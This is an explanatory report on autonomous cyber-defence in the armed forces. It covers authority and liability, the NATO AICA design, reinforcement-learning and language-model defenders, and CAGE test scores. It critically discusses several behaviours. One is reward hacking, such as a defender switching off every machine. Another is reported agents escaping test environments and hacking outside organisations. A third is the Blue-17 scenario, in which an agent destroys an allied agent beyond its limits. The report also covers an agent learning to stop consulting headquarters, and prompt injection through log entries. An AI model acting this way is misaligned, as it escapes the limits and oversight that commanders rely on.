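# Autonomous cyber-defence in the armed forces: authority, responsibility and civil use

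## What autonomous cyber-defence is and why armed forces want it

Autonomous cyber-defence is the use of software that detects attacks on a computer network and then chooses and carries out responses without a person approving each one. These responses are meant to stop or limit an attack, for example by blocking traffic, cutting a machine off from the rest of the network or revoking a user's account. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack et al., 2023), a joint study by the policy research centres CETaS at the Alan Turing Institute in London and CSET at Georgetown University in Washington, found that armed forces and intelligence agencies have led the work on systems that act. Most other researchers had worked on detection. In the literature the study reviewed, applications of AI to detection outnumbered applications to response by five to one.

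### One intrusion, handled twice

An invented example shows what the software changes. At 02:00 an intruder uses a stolen password to log in to a workstation at a military supply depot. The intruder's speed is based on real incidents, but the defenders' timings are assumptions. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) found that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first machine to a second one. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) mentions an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes.

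At 02:02 detection software raises an alert. At 02:04 the intruder starts copying files out. An analyst with a queue of other alerts opens this one at 02:12, spends eight minutes checking whether the account's owner is travelling, and at 02:20 asks the duty officer for permission to isolate the affected workstation. At 02:29 the intruder moves on to a server that holds a depot's fuel orders. The officer approves at 02:35, and the analyst isolates the workstation, which the intruder no longer needs. The queue and the wait for the officer took up 25 of the 33 minutes between alert and approval.

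Now suppose the depot runs an autonomous system. At 02:02 it isolates the workstation and revokes the account, before any file has left. The analyst reads the record at 02:12 and confirms or reverses the action. But the login may have been genuine, made by a supply officer working late from a hotel abroad. In that case the alert was a false positive (harmless activity that the system classified as an attack), and the officer lost access for ten minutes without a person deciding to revoke it.

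A quicker analyst would have saved the depot without an autonomous system, so the case doesn't show how often armies need such systems. That need depends on how fast real intruders do harm.

### What counts as autonomous

Much security software acts by itself but is automatic rather than autonomous. Antivirus software, for example, quarantines a file that matches a known virus by moving it to a place where it cannot run. The software doesn't choose this response, because the vendor's engineers chose it when they wrote the program. The same is true if the software uses machine learning to detect viruses, as long as every match leads to the same response.

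A firewall rule that blocks any address after twenty failed logins in a minute is also automated rather than autonomous. It is a very short playbook, a fixed sequence of response actions that people wrote in advance. Even a playbook with many steps only carries out those prewritten actions.

A cyber-defence agent is autonomous if it chooses a response and carries it out without waiting for a person's approval. For example, if three servers show signs of intrusion and one of them handles fuel orders, the agent might isolate any of them, revoke accounts, or keep watching. A system that recommends one of these actions and waits for approval is a decision aid, even if its recommendations are sophisticated.

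The line between automated and autonomous defence is blurred, because a playbook with several hundred branches starts to look as if it is making choices. A workable test is whether a person chose this response for this kind of situation. A firewall rule passes because an administrator chose it and can explain it. An autonomous agent's response does not, because people chose the agent's training and the range of permitted actions but not the particular server it acted on.

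The 2023 study also emphasises a system's ability to choose its own actions. The working definition in its American edition, CSET's *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, covers strengthening systems in advance, managing the network and its devices, detecting threats, and responding to and recovering from intrusions, all "without direct human tasking". The systems "independently compose and implement safe, proportionate and effective courses of action". In the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, programs attacked and defended against one another without human involvement. In the study, Lohn and colleagues nonetheless rated these programs as not particularly autonomous, because people had prescribed most of the techniques.

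That definition requires responses to be safe and proportionate, so it excludes a system that chooses a reckless response, which is the kind a commander or a court most needs to classify. This report therefore drops those adjectives and calls cyber-defence autonomous if the software chooses among responses and carries them out without approval of each one. Whether a system meets these conditions is not a good guide to how dangerous it is. A faulty virus signature can make ordinary antivirus software quarantine a file that thousands of computers need to start.

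Permission can also vary from action to action. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The same system might block an address without approval but need approval to wipe a computer. Most of the experts whom CSET and CETaS consulted regarded such partial autonomy as a necessary stage towards fuller autonomy. A person on the loop may be too slow to stop an action. If isolating a server takes one second, the supervisor can only roll it back afterwards, restoring the earlier state. Some actions, such as permanently wiping a disk, cannot be rolled back.

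The last question is where the system may act. Its own network consists of the computers that the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to work and sets its permissions) owns or has permission to control. The depot can drop an attacker's traffic at its own firewall. It could also, in principle, break into the machine that sends the traffic and shut it down. Either would stop the attack, but the sending machine may well belong to a dentist whose computer the attacker has hijacked. CSET excluded action beyond the defended network from its vision of autonomous cyber-defence. In an early NATO design, agents destroy enemy malware on the battlefield, but this too is malware that has got into friendly systems. Military commands have wider ambitions, and the law changes a good deal once a system acts outside its own network.

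### Authority, responsibility, accountability and liability

Suppose the depot's system isolates the fuel server by mistake and a convoy leaves without fuel. People will ask who is to blame, which involves several questions that can have different answers.

Authority is permission to act. The command may have allowed the system to isolate servers, or only workstations. Responsibility for an act lies with whoever the act is attributed to. No existing legal system attributes acts to software, so the isolation has to count as the act of an operator, a commander, the army or the state. Accountability means having to explain an act and face the consequences. An officer may have to tell an inquiry why the system had permission to act on the fuel server, and may lose their post over the answer. Liability means having to pay, and it may fall on a contractor who was never at the depot.

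These are distinct even in ordinary cases. A commander can have full authority for a decision and still have to account for it when it goes badly. A company can owe damages for a product although nobody in it deserves punishment. They can diverge further with autonomous systems, because the person who granted permission may have done so months earlier and for a whole class of actions. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US Army's cyber research institute, observes that existing frameworks assume either a human decision-maker or a narrow tool under direct supervision.

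### The argument from speed

Lohn and colleagues point out that an agent loses its speed advantage if it has to wait for approval at every step. Anyone who wants that speed must therefore give permission in advance. This argument is the core of the military case, and it holds only if intruders can do harm faster than people can respond.

Some attackers move fast. CrowdStrike calls the interval between first access and movement to another system the breakout time. The 29-minute average for 2025 was 65% faster than the year before, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024, and the fastest breakout took 27 seconds. Criminal groups often divide the work, with one breaking in and then handing its access to another, which may deploy ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in incidents investigated by Google's security firm Mandiant, the median time from break-in to hand-off fell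 from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

Hand-offs from one group of attackers to another appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The interval has fallen to 22 seconds because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The figure therefore marks when the second group could start work, and damage comes later. Both companies also sell security services and count the cases that reach them, and the training institute SANS warns that such statistics reflect each firm's own view of the field. Official guidance is vaguer. In NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026), the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand wrote that attackers increasingly use AI for speed and scale, and called human oversight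 essential.

Lohn and colleagues replied in 2023 that people are "not entirely outmatched". Copying large files takes time, and even an automated attacker may go slowly to avoid notice. Some tasks can therefore stay at human speed, and in others people can guide and adjust the system during the fight. Mandiant's newer figures give this modest claim some support. Across its 2025 cases, the median dwell time, which is how long an intruder stays inside before anyone notices, was 14 days, up from 11, and for espionage it was 122 days.

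A dwell time of 14 days means that the intruder went undetected for 14 days, so defenders could not use that time to respond. The figure shows that in many intrusions the delay lies in detection, and a system that can isolate a machine in one second is of little use against an intruder it has not detected. CSET similarly concluded that not every situation needs an autonomous agent, and that funders should look first to those in which speed is the limiting factor.

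The fastest figures come from criminals after money, while the spies who target governments tend to be patient, so the military argument has to rest on attacks meant to destroy. Lohn and colleagues give the example of HermeticWiper, malware that Russia launched against Ukraine on the eve of the 2022 invasion. It made computers unusable by deleting software they need to start. Engineers identified, analysed and named it within hours, but defenders did not act on enough machines soon enough, and at least a month later it was still disabling Ukrainian computers.

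The case for autonomous cyber-defence also rests on attacks conducted by AI. Dotterrer and colleagues treat an attack of September 2025 as the first documented autonomous cyberattack. Someone used Anthropic's Claude model to break into several networks at once with little human direction. They reason that defenders must now expect attacks that advance as fast as a language model can generate text. Kutscher, however, wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Evidence from 2026 better supports the Army's researchers. Lawrence reported in *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026) that by September several leading AI companies had disclosed that their own agents had escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations. Dotterrer and colleagues also note that one person can deploy an offensive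 agent with little infrastructure, whereas a defensive agent needs integration, validation and an organisation's agreement.

A system that acts quickly can also do harm quickly when it is wrong. At the conference Lawrence covered, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, said that static defences will not work against AI-enabled attacks. He also said he could not accept an agent making a configuration change he did not understand, because an infantryman in contact with the enemy might be on the other end of the circuit. On this evidence, the case for giving systems advance permission to take quick, reversible steps in the first minutes of an intrusion is good, but it is weak for actions that can wait half an hour or that nobody can undo.

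Armed forces want autonomous cyber-defence for reasons besides speed. The NATO group behind the early agent design expected human experts to be scarce on any battlefield, and a ship or vehicle may have no specialist aboard and no reliable link to one. Britain's defence laboratory Dstl funds a programme, described in QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, to develop military platforms and networks that defend and repair themselves. Another reason is the volume of work. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that an agent had finished in two days work that took a support officer six months. That is a strong argument for machine analysis, but it does not by itself show that the machine should act on the analysis alone.

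### From no deployments in 2023 to live networks in 2026

A study published by Lohn and colleagues in June 2023 indicated that no autonomous cyber-defence system was in operational use. They had interviewed 23 people from government, universities, defence research, industry and international law in Britain, the United States and Australia, reviewed the literature, and examined the code of training environments and agents. Those methods could have missed a secret deployment, but they were enough to show the state of the field. Lohn and colleagues expected the full ambition to take years to achieve, and were thinking mainly of agents that learn by trial and error in simulated networks. Three years later, Dotterrer and colleagues described agents built on large language models as the predominant kind.

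During 2026 a task force at US Army Cyber Command trained AI agents in an isolated test environment and then let them work inside the Army's part of the Pentagon's network (Lawrence, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, 2026). In late October the Army announced that it had chosen Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a $2.6 million pilot of agents meant to take defensive measures faster than a human operator can (Harper, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*, 2026). According to The Record, Britain plans a civil counterpart called Cyber Shield, in which agents would defend critical infrastructure in real time under the control of the organisations that own it.

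It is harder to say how autonomous the Army's agents are. Eubank described all current work as human-in-the-loop. But Ceder also reports that staff watch the agents perform routine tasks and that each team of agents checks in with its human team daily. That sounds closer to human-on-the-loop, at least for the routine work. A governance board inside the command decides which tasks an agent may later do unsupervised.

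## How a defence system decides and acts

A board that decides which tasks an agent may do alone needs to know what happens between an alert and a response. NATO's research group IST-152 worked on this from 2016 to 2019 and published a detailed design for a military agent. Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019) set out a reference architecture, a common plan of the parts an agent needs and how they connect, in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*. They wanted agents from different NATO countries to be able to work together. They knew of no existing agent with the abilities they described, and they left some parts, such as how agents negotiate with one another, for later research.

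The agent repeatedly gathers data, judges what is happening, chooses a response, carries it out and learns from the result. While judging and choosing, it can consult other agents, headquarters or a human operator, if it can reach them.

### Why the agent must work when cut off

The group considered only a single military platform, such as a vehicle, ship or drone, with several computers on board, at least one of which the enemy has or may have infected. Conventional defence sends data from every machine to a central site, where analysts and powerful software look for malware and repair machines remotely. This often fails on a battlefield because the enemy may jam the radio, or the platform may keep radio silence to hide its position. The crew rarely have the skill or the time to hunt for malware, and a drone has no crew. The agent therefore has to carry everything it needs on board, including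 a model of the platform, a list of possible actions and a set of goals.

This argument covers only some military systems. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018) left office systems, and command systems in peacetime, to security centres with human staff. It proposed autonomous agents for weapons, communications, the automation that runs a ship, and command systems in combat. Under this division, human staff would probably defend the supply depot in the earlier example and much of the network on which the US Army now runs its agents. The case for autonomy there has to rest on speed and volume of work rather than on isolation.

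When the radio works, headquarters can observe the agent, direct it and change its software. Suppose the agent is running a suspicious application in a sandbox, a sealed area where software can do no harm, and asks headquarters whether to delete it. If an authenticated order comes back, the agent checks that it can comply, acts and reports the result. If no answer comes, the agent decides for itself. This is sensible for an isolated vehicle, but it lets an enemy remove the agent's supervision by jamming the radio.

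### Sensing and judging

The agent's sensors collect logs, network traffic, changes to files and data about the agent's own health. The software then puts these into a common format and removes duplicates. It does the same with messages from friendly agents, because an enemy may try to feed it false data. Almost every reading requires a request to the operating system, which malware may intercept, so an agent that needs to stay hidden should take readings only when it has a use for them.

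The next component compares the readings with a record of normal behaviour. Kott and colleagues expected this to be feasible because most army systems have precisely defined operating parameters. Their example is a vehicle that picks up malware from infected maintenance equipment. The agent detects nothing until the computer that manages the vehicle opens an unusual connection to the battle management system, which the crew use to report and receive orders. It then marks both systems as suspect, and its suspicion increases when the battle management system fails an integrity check. When the malware spreads to the radios, the agent detects the attempt but not its success. It gives the vehicle's computer the highest probability of being compromised only once the vehicle starts to respond oddly.

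This stage therefore produces a list of suspicions of varying strength, with gaps, and everything the agent does next depends on how it handles both.

### Choosing a response

Planning relies on two functions. One takes the current state of the platform and returns the feasible actions. The other takes a state and an action and returns the states that might follow. The planner applies them in turn to build a tree of possible futures, which it has to prune because the number of branches can grow exponentially.

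For instance, a system file has changed on a vehicle in combat, and the agent detects a radio transmission it has never seen before. The agent could do nothing, shut down one radio or shut down the whole computer system. Shutting down the radio might end the transmission, but the second function may predict that a weapon will then malfunction. The planner can reject the action for that reason only if someone has modelled the link between the radio and the weapon, or if the agent has learned it.

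A separate component scores the plans against the agent's goals, which may include keeping data intact, protecting the crew and completing the mission. The weight given to each goal can change with the situation. If the vehicle is parked and the attack is familiar, the agent may plant a fake password file and see whether the intruder opens it, to find out who is attacking. In combat it would restore the damaged file from a backup. When time is short, the agent takes one of the first plans instead of waiting for better ones, so it compares the fewest alternatives when a mistake may do the most harm.

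A workshop that the same group held in Prague produced a more cautious scheme. In the report, Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, the agent starts with the cheapest method and moves on only if that gives no acceptable answer:

1. It looks for a known pattern that it learned before deployment.
2. It runs a learning algorithm on board, if it has the power and the time.
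3. It asks a human operator, if it can reach one soon enough.
4. It searches a few moves ahead, as a chess program does.
5. It falls back on a fail-safe response that people chose before the mission.

A review step checks each proposal before the agent acts on it. If every other method fails, the agent uses a fail-safe, which could be to do nothing or to shut down. The workshop report also considers letting the agent act at this stage with less confidence than it would normally need, which is a risky default because the other methods have already failed.

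### Carrying it out, and the limits on destruction

The agent needs administrator privileges to carry out a plan. With these it can remove software, change user accounts, redirect traffic and set up decoys. Kott and colleagues want each action to be all or nothing, so that a failure halfway does not leave a computer in an unknown condition. The agent then checks whether the command ran and, separately, whether it had the intended effect. For example, a firewall may accept a new rule while the intruder continues by another route.

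On a larger network, the program that chooses a response often runs on a different machine from the one that has to carry it out. *A Case for Network-wide Orchestration of Host-based Intrusion Detection and Response* (2025) describes a central orchestrator that receives alerts from monitoring software on each computer. It can send those computers new modules for closer inspection, without restarting them, or slow particular traffic to stop an infection from spreading.

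Kott and colleagues would let an agent take destructive actions, such as deleting or quarantining software, only under rules of engagement and only on the computer where it resides. They also say it must be able to weigh the risks against the benefits. They concede that nobody can guarantee the result, and that the agent may break a friendly computer or corrupt important data. But they argue that in war this risk must be weighed against the death or destruction the enemy may cause if the agent does nothing. Theron and colleagues add that a safe agent calls for human help or enters a fail-safe mode when it might do harm, and destroys itself if it has no other option.

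The architecture's main scenario is hard to reconcile with the second limit. It follows an agent called Blue-17 for 28 seconds (the timings are illustrative). Within 0.2 seconds of starting up, Blue-17 detects probable malware on its device. It requests instructions from headquarters, gets no reply, and at three seconds queries two neighbouring agents, whose replies do not arrive in time either. At twelve seconds it diverts the malware into a decoy system, because its confidence in its assessment is too low to justify destroying it. At 23 seconds a late reply arrives from one neighbour, Blue-23, with an invalid signature. Blue-17 concludes that the enemy has taken over Blue-23. It then destroys Blue-23, which runs on another device, and installs a copy of itself there.

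The architecture allows an agent to copy itself to a friendly computer under exceptional and well-specified conditions, and software on the other device authenticated the replacement. But Blue-17 destroyed an allied agent on a computer where Blue-17 did not reside, because of one bad signature that a fault in Blue-23's keys could also have produced. It had acted more cautiously against the malware. Since the agent used to illustrate the design seems to break the design's own limit, stating the limit in a document is not enough, and the software that carries out commands has to enforce it.

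Limits on each agent do not limit what a group of agents does together. The workshop report gives the example of network gateways that each learn to slow down when traffic from one source surges. This may be the right response for one gateway, but if all of them do it in an emergency, the network slows down when people need it most.

### Learning from the result

The agent stores its experience as episodes, each a sequence of actions and observations with a value for the state that followed. In one made-up episode, the agent finds an unexpected file and deletes it, later observes enemy traffic, and records a value of −0.09. In another, it finds such a file but plants a fake password file instead, then receives an alert from another computer and records a value of −0.57. An agent comparing the two would delete the file next time.

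Yet the alert may mean that the decoy worked. Kott and colleagues sketch a way to compute values in which experts rate how strongly each observation indicates enemy activity, and the agent adds up these ratings as a penalty. An agent that learned from this score would do better by detecting less enemy activity, which shows how easily a plausible score can reward the wrong behaviour. Kott and colleagues call the method illustrative and not really workable.

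The scenario also describes three degrees of learning during a mission. The agent may learn nothing, may record what it meets for later analysis without changing its behaviour, or may change its behaviour and even its goals. Once learning has changed an agent, it needs certifying again because people tested the earlier version. An agent whose calls to headquarters often fail might also learn to stop calling, which the scenario mentions as something to prevent.

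### Building the decision-maker by reinforcement learning

The architecture does not specify what kind of software chooses the action. Researchers have mostly built this software with reinforcement learning or language models.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, drew on a workshop of 25 specialists to explain how this applies to networks. The *state* is the full condition of the network at one moment, including every file and connection and everything the attacker controls. The *observation* is the part of it that the agent receives, such as one bit per machine for whether a detector has found malware there. An *action* is something the agent can do in one step, such as scanning or restoring a machine. The *reward* is a number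 that the agent receives after each step. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so as to maximise the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

CAGE 2, a widely used simulator, models a company network of 13 computers. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) describes an agent that observes 52 bits, four for each computer, and chooses among 145 actions. These are versions of six basic moves: wait, monitor, analyse, remove malware, restore a machine and place a decoy. The researchers trained each agent in the simulator for 2.5 million steps. Nobody could allow that much trial and error on a working network, so the agent learns in simulation and can learn only what the simulation contains.

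The reward is the hardest part to get right. In an invented network of ten machines, the defender receives a reward of −1 for every machine that is running malware at the end of a step. Over 100 steps, a competent defender that lets malware run on two machines for five steps each scores −10. A defender that switches off all ten machines at the start scores 0, the best possible score, because malware cannot run on a machine that is off. This makes the network useless, but the reward does not measure whether the network is usable. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high score in this way, without defending anything.

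One fix is to subtract a point for every machine that is off at the end of each step, so that switching everything off loses 1,000 points. But the penalty is then the same for an infected machine as for a disconnected one, and the same for the canteen's computer as for the server that holds the fuel orders. Each further fix requires someone to judge what matters more and express that judgement in numbers.

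CAGE 2 has no such off switch among its actions, but its reward reflects judgements of this kind. According to *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the defender loses 0.1 points a turn for each workstation on which the attacker has administrator access and 1 point for each server. It loses 10 points when the attacker disrupts the operational server, and 1 point whenever it restores a machine. The defender therefore loses as many points for ten captured workstations as for one captured server, and as many for restoring a workstation as for leaving it in the attacker's hands for ten turns, if the attacker goes no further. To rule out trivial defences, the designers also gave the attacker a foothold on one computer that the defender cannot restore.

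Other distortions come from what the simulation leaves out. Hicks and colleagues warn that an agent trained without simulated users may learn to defend well while seriously disrupting normal traffic. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) therefore adds machines to CAGE 2 that matter for confidentiality, integrity or availability but that the standard reward ignores, to study what happens when protecting them conflicts with maximising that reward. Bates and colleagues point out that the timing of rewards can also mislead, because an attacker may capture a machine and lose it within one step, before the simulator calculates the reward. The agent then gets the same score as if nothing had happened, although on a real network the attacker might already have copied the machine's files.

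Bates and colleagues found that simple rewards, such as one point for each step in which no machine is compromised, could produce agents that used costly actions sparingly without any penalty for using them. However, those agents chose from a short list of fairly mild actions. If the list included an off switch, an agent could earn the same reward through the shutdown strategy. Designers therefore have to choose an agent's available actions and its rewards together.

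### Building it from a language model

A language model only produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by putting it inside a program that offers it tools, such as one that searches login records or one that isolates a machine. The model reads an alert and writes a request for a tool in a fixed format. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and this repeats until the model produces a report or a plan.

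At the supply depot, the model might read the alert about the 02:00 login and request the account's earlier logins. None came from that country, so it checks the officer's travel bookings and finds a hotel there. It then recommends phoning the officer instead of isolating the workstation. An agent that observes four bits per machine could not have used the hotel booking. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) credits language models with this ability to process logs and alerts as text and to draw on security knowledge from their training. They are weak at long plans, for which reinforcement learning is better suited.

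That system tries to combine the two strengths. Its developers trained a model on incident logs paired with response plans and written reasoning. The model also predicts which alerts should appear as its plan proceeds. If the real alerts differ, it stops, corrects its assessment of the attack and plans again. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) divides the work. A conventional planner ranks the damaged parts of the network by urgency, one language model proposes how to recover the most urgent part, and another turns the proposal into commands and checks. The two approaches can also be combined during training. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), a language model writes the rewards from which a reinforcement-learning agent learns, so the problem of choosing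 their values passes to the language model.

A language model can also produce a fluent plan that would do damage. *AgentSOC* (2026) warns of recommendations that are unsafe or impossible on the network in question, and checks each proposal against the network's layout, access rights and policies. *PocketAgents* (2026) goes further by giving the model no direct control over the network. The model investigates and files a report in a fixed format, a separate file lists the actions the model may request, and ordinary software checks each request before anything on the network changes. Blue-17 lacked this kind of enforcement. It also helps if an attacker hides instructions in a file name or log entry that the model will read, since a deceived model can still request only the actions on its list.

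A permitted action may still be the wrong one. *COHORT* (2026) treats a control as unusable if it stops an attack but breaks legitimate services, and tests new defences by replaying the attack on a copy of the network. This works for changes that can wait for a test, but in the first seconds of an intrusion the agent has to act on probabilities because there is no time to run one.

### When acting is worth the risk

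Suppose an agent receives an alert that has probability p of being a real attack, and must decide whether to isolate a machine. If the alert is false, isolating the machine loses work worth C. If the attack is real and the agent does nothing, the loss is L. Assume for now that isolation stops a real attack completely and causes no loss in that case.

Isolating the machine then has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and doing nothing has an expected cost of pL. Isolation is the better choice when

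pL > (1 − p)C, that is, when p > C/(C + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, which is how certain the agent must be before it takes this action. If a missed attack does nine times as much harm as a wrong isolation, the threshold is 0.1, and the agent should act at that level of certainty even though it will usually be wrong. If a wrong isolation does nine times as much harm as a missed attack, the threshold is 0.9. The first case might be an ordinary workstation, and the second a server that a convoy is waiting for.

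The threshold depends on what isolation is assumed to do. If isolation stops only half of real attacks, the benefit of acting is halved and the threshold becomes C/(C + L/2), which raises 0.1 to about 0.18. If isolation does harm C even when the attack is real, because people lose the machine either way, the agent should act only when p exceeds C/L. When C is 9 and L is 1, p can never exceed C/L, so the agent should not isolate the machine even when an attack is certain.

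Each action on each machine has its own threshold, so one agent needs many. An action that is easy to undo has a lower C and therefore a lower threshold, which is why it makes sense to let software block an address on weak evidence but not wipe a disk. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) describes ADEPTS, a system from 2003 that already matched the severity of its response to its confidence that an attacker had reached a given goal. It also lowered its rating of a response each time that response failed.

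An agent trained by reinforcement learning also has thresholds, but nobody wrote them down. Hicks and colleagues give a typical set of rewards: −2 for a compromised machine, −1 for restoring one and +0.1 for not intervening. If malware would last only one step, restoring the machine is the better choice when the probability p that it is compromised exceeds 0.55. If the malware would stay for ten steps, and later rewards count in full, the threshold falls to 0.055. Both calculations ignore spread and reinfection. A commander who approved those three rewards would have approved both thresholds, probably without knowing it. One remedy is to vary the weights and see how the results change. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) does this by recalculating its agents' scores with different weights for the losses caused by attacks and by defensive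 actions. A language model told to "act proportionately" has no visible threshold unless its developers make it estimate p and let other software apply the rule.

### How much an alert is worth

The rule needs a value for p, and a detector's accuracy does not supply one. Suppose a network produces a million events a day, of which ten are hostile. A detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless events. It sounds excellent. On an average day it raises 9.9 correct alerts, but it also flags 0.1% of 999,990 harmless events, which gives about 1,000 false positives. The chance that any one alert is right is

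9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.01, or about 1%.

Attacks are so rare among the events that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alerts than real ones. With a threshold of 0.1, the agent should not isolate a machine on one such alert. Doing so would be justified only if a missed attack did about 100 times as much harm as a wrong isolation, and it would lead to about a thousand wrong isolations a day. The numbers here are invented, but the volume is plausible. AgentSOC cites surveys in which the security centres of large companies receive more than 100,000 alerts a day. Language-model agents have the same problem. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) found that most of those built for incident response rely on other software to detect attacks, so they start from its alerts, including the false ones.

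A second detector can help a great deal. Suppose it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Both detectors flag 99% of 99% of the ten attacks, which is 9.8 a day. Both wrongly flag 0.1% of 0.1% of the harmless events, which is about one a day. The chance that a double alert is right is

9.8 / (9.8 + 1) ≈ 0.91, or about 91%.

That is enough even for the action with a threshold of 0.9.

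Real alerts are seldom independent, however, because whatever causes a false alarm in one detector tends to cause one in others. A backup program that copies thousands of files at three in the morning can set off one alarm for the volume of data and another for the hour. Two products may use the same list of suspicious addresses and share its errors. The second alert may even be a repeat of the first, since the output of intrusion detectors often becomes input for other analysis tools, as the workshop report by Kott and colleagues notes. An agent that counts such a repeat as confirmation will be far too confident.

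A modest overlap between the detectors' errors is enough to undo the gain. Suppose that when the first detector wrongly flags a harmless event, the second flags it too in 10% of cases instead of 0.1%. There are then about 100 false double alerts a day and the same 9.8 correct ones, so the chance that a double alert is right drops from 91% to about 9%, below even the lower threshold of 0.1. Before a command lets software act on "two confirmations", it should measure how often its detectors are wrong about the same event.

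Signs of an attack are stronger evidence when they have different causes. A strange login and an unusual volume of traffic may both come from one employee on a business trip, but that employee has little reason to open a fake password file. Planting one takes almost no effort and disturbs nobody, so an agent can do it on an alert that is only 1% likely to be right, and reserve isolation for cases in which someone opens the file.

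## What tests show about performance and error

To set confidence thresholds, a command needs to know how often its software is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do. Nobody can measure this by exposing a working military network to real attacks, so almost all the published evidence comes from competitions and simulators.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016 DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven teams each entered a computer system that had to work without human help. All seven systems received the same specially written programs, which contained hidden flaws. Each had to find the flaws, patch its own copies and break into its rivals' copies. Mayhem, entered by the company ForAllSecure, won.

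DARPA's scoring charged defenders for disruption. In every round, a team's score for each program was

availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ran from 0 to 1, and it fell if a patched program stopped working properly, slowed down or used more memory. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the program and 1 if any did. Evaluation ran from 1 to 2 and rose with the number of rivals the team broke into. A team that broke into no rivals would have an evaluation of 1. If its patch kept every attacker out but halved availability, it would score 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1, the same as if it had left the flaw alone and let a rival in. Installing a patch also took the program out of service for a round, so a team could lose more by fixing an obscure flaw than by ignoring it.

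DARPA could measure disruption this accurately because it had commissioned the programs and knew what each should do. The programs also ran on a stripped-down operating system built for the contest. An army has no complete list of what its network should be doing at any moment, so testers have since had to estimate the disruption.

### The CAGE challenges

Most tests of autonomous defenders now use the CAGE challenges, public competitions that defence scientists from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States run on a simulator called CybORG. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), the first two challenges simulate a small company network and the third simulates a network of drones. The second challenge, CAGE 2, uses the 13-computer network described earlier.

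*Beyond CAGE* (2022) reports that the organisers scored entries in the early challenges by running each defender for 30, 50 and 100 steps against three attackers, without telling it which one it faced. One attacker heads straight for the operational server, one wanders through the network and one does nothing. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the scores of one winning entry. Across 1,000 runs of 100 steps, the entry averaged −8.09 against the direct attacker, −4.58 against the wandering one and 0, the best possible score, against the inactive one.

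The defender loses 10 points for each step in which the attacker holds the operational server, so the developers concluded that on average the server was never compromised. However, the average could hide rare but serious failures: if the attacker held the server for ten steps in eight of every hundred runs, and nothing else went wrong, the average would still be −8. The perfect score of 0 is also weak evidence about false positives unless the simulated network contains harmless activity that looks hostile.

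Some of what agents learned may have been specific to a faulty simulator. *CybORG++* (2024) lists bugs in CAGE 2, including defensive actions that did not work as intended. For example, the simulator mixed up a decoy for a file-transfer program with one for a web server. According to the paper, the bugs probably influenced the strategies that agents learned.

CAGE 4 is larger than CAGE 2 and has a more military setting. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a headquarters, two deployed networks and a contractor's network, where the attacker starts. Each of the five defending agents sees only its own part of the system. They have the same basic moves as in CAGE 2 and can also block or allow traffic between zones. Simulated users work on the network and occasionally fall for phishing, which gives the attacker another machine.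 The defenders lose points when users cannot work or reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts a service.

KEEP, one of the best entries in the CAGE 4 challenge, scored −193.68 over 500 steps. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) reports a rerun that scored −191.34, which supports the published figure. The score is harder to interpret because the simulator deducts one point for every restore, a penalty missing from the challenge's published reward tables. This penalty makes up 41.4% of KEEP's loss, which implies about 80 restores in each 500-step run. The ranking is also uncertain because KEEP chooses partly at random. Two runs of the identical defender on the same simulated networks differed by up to 14.9 points, while only 4.65 points separated first and second place on the leaderboard.

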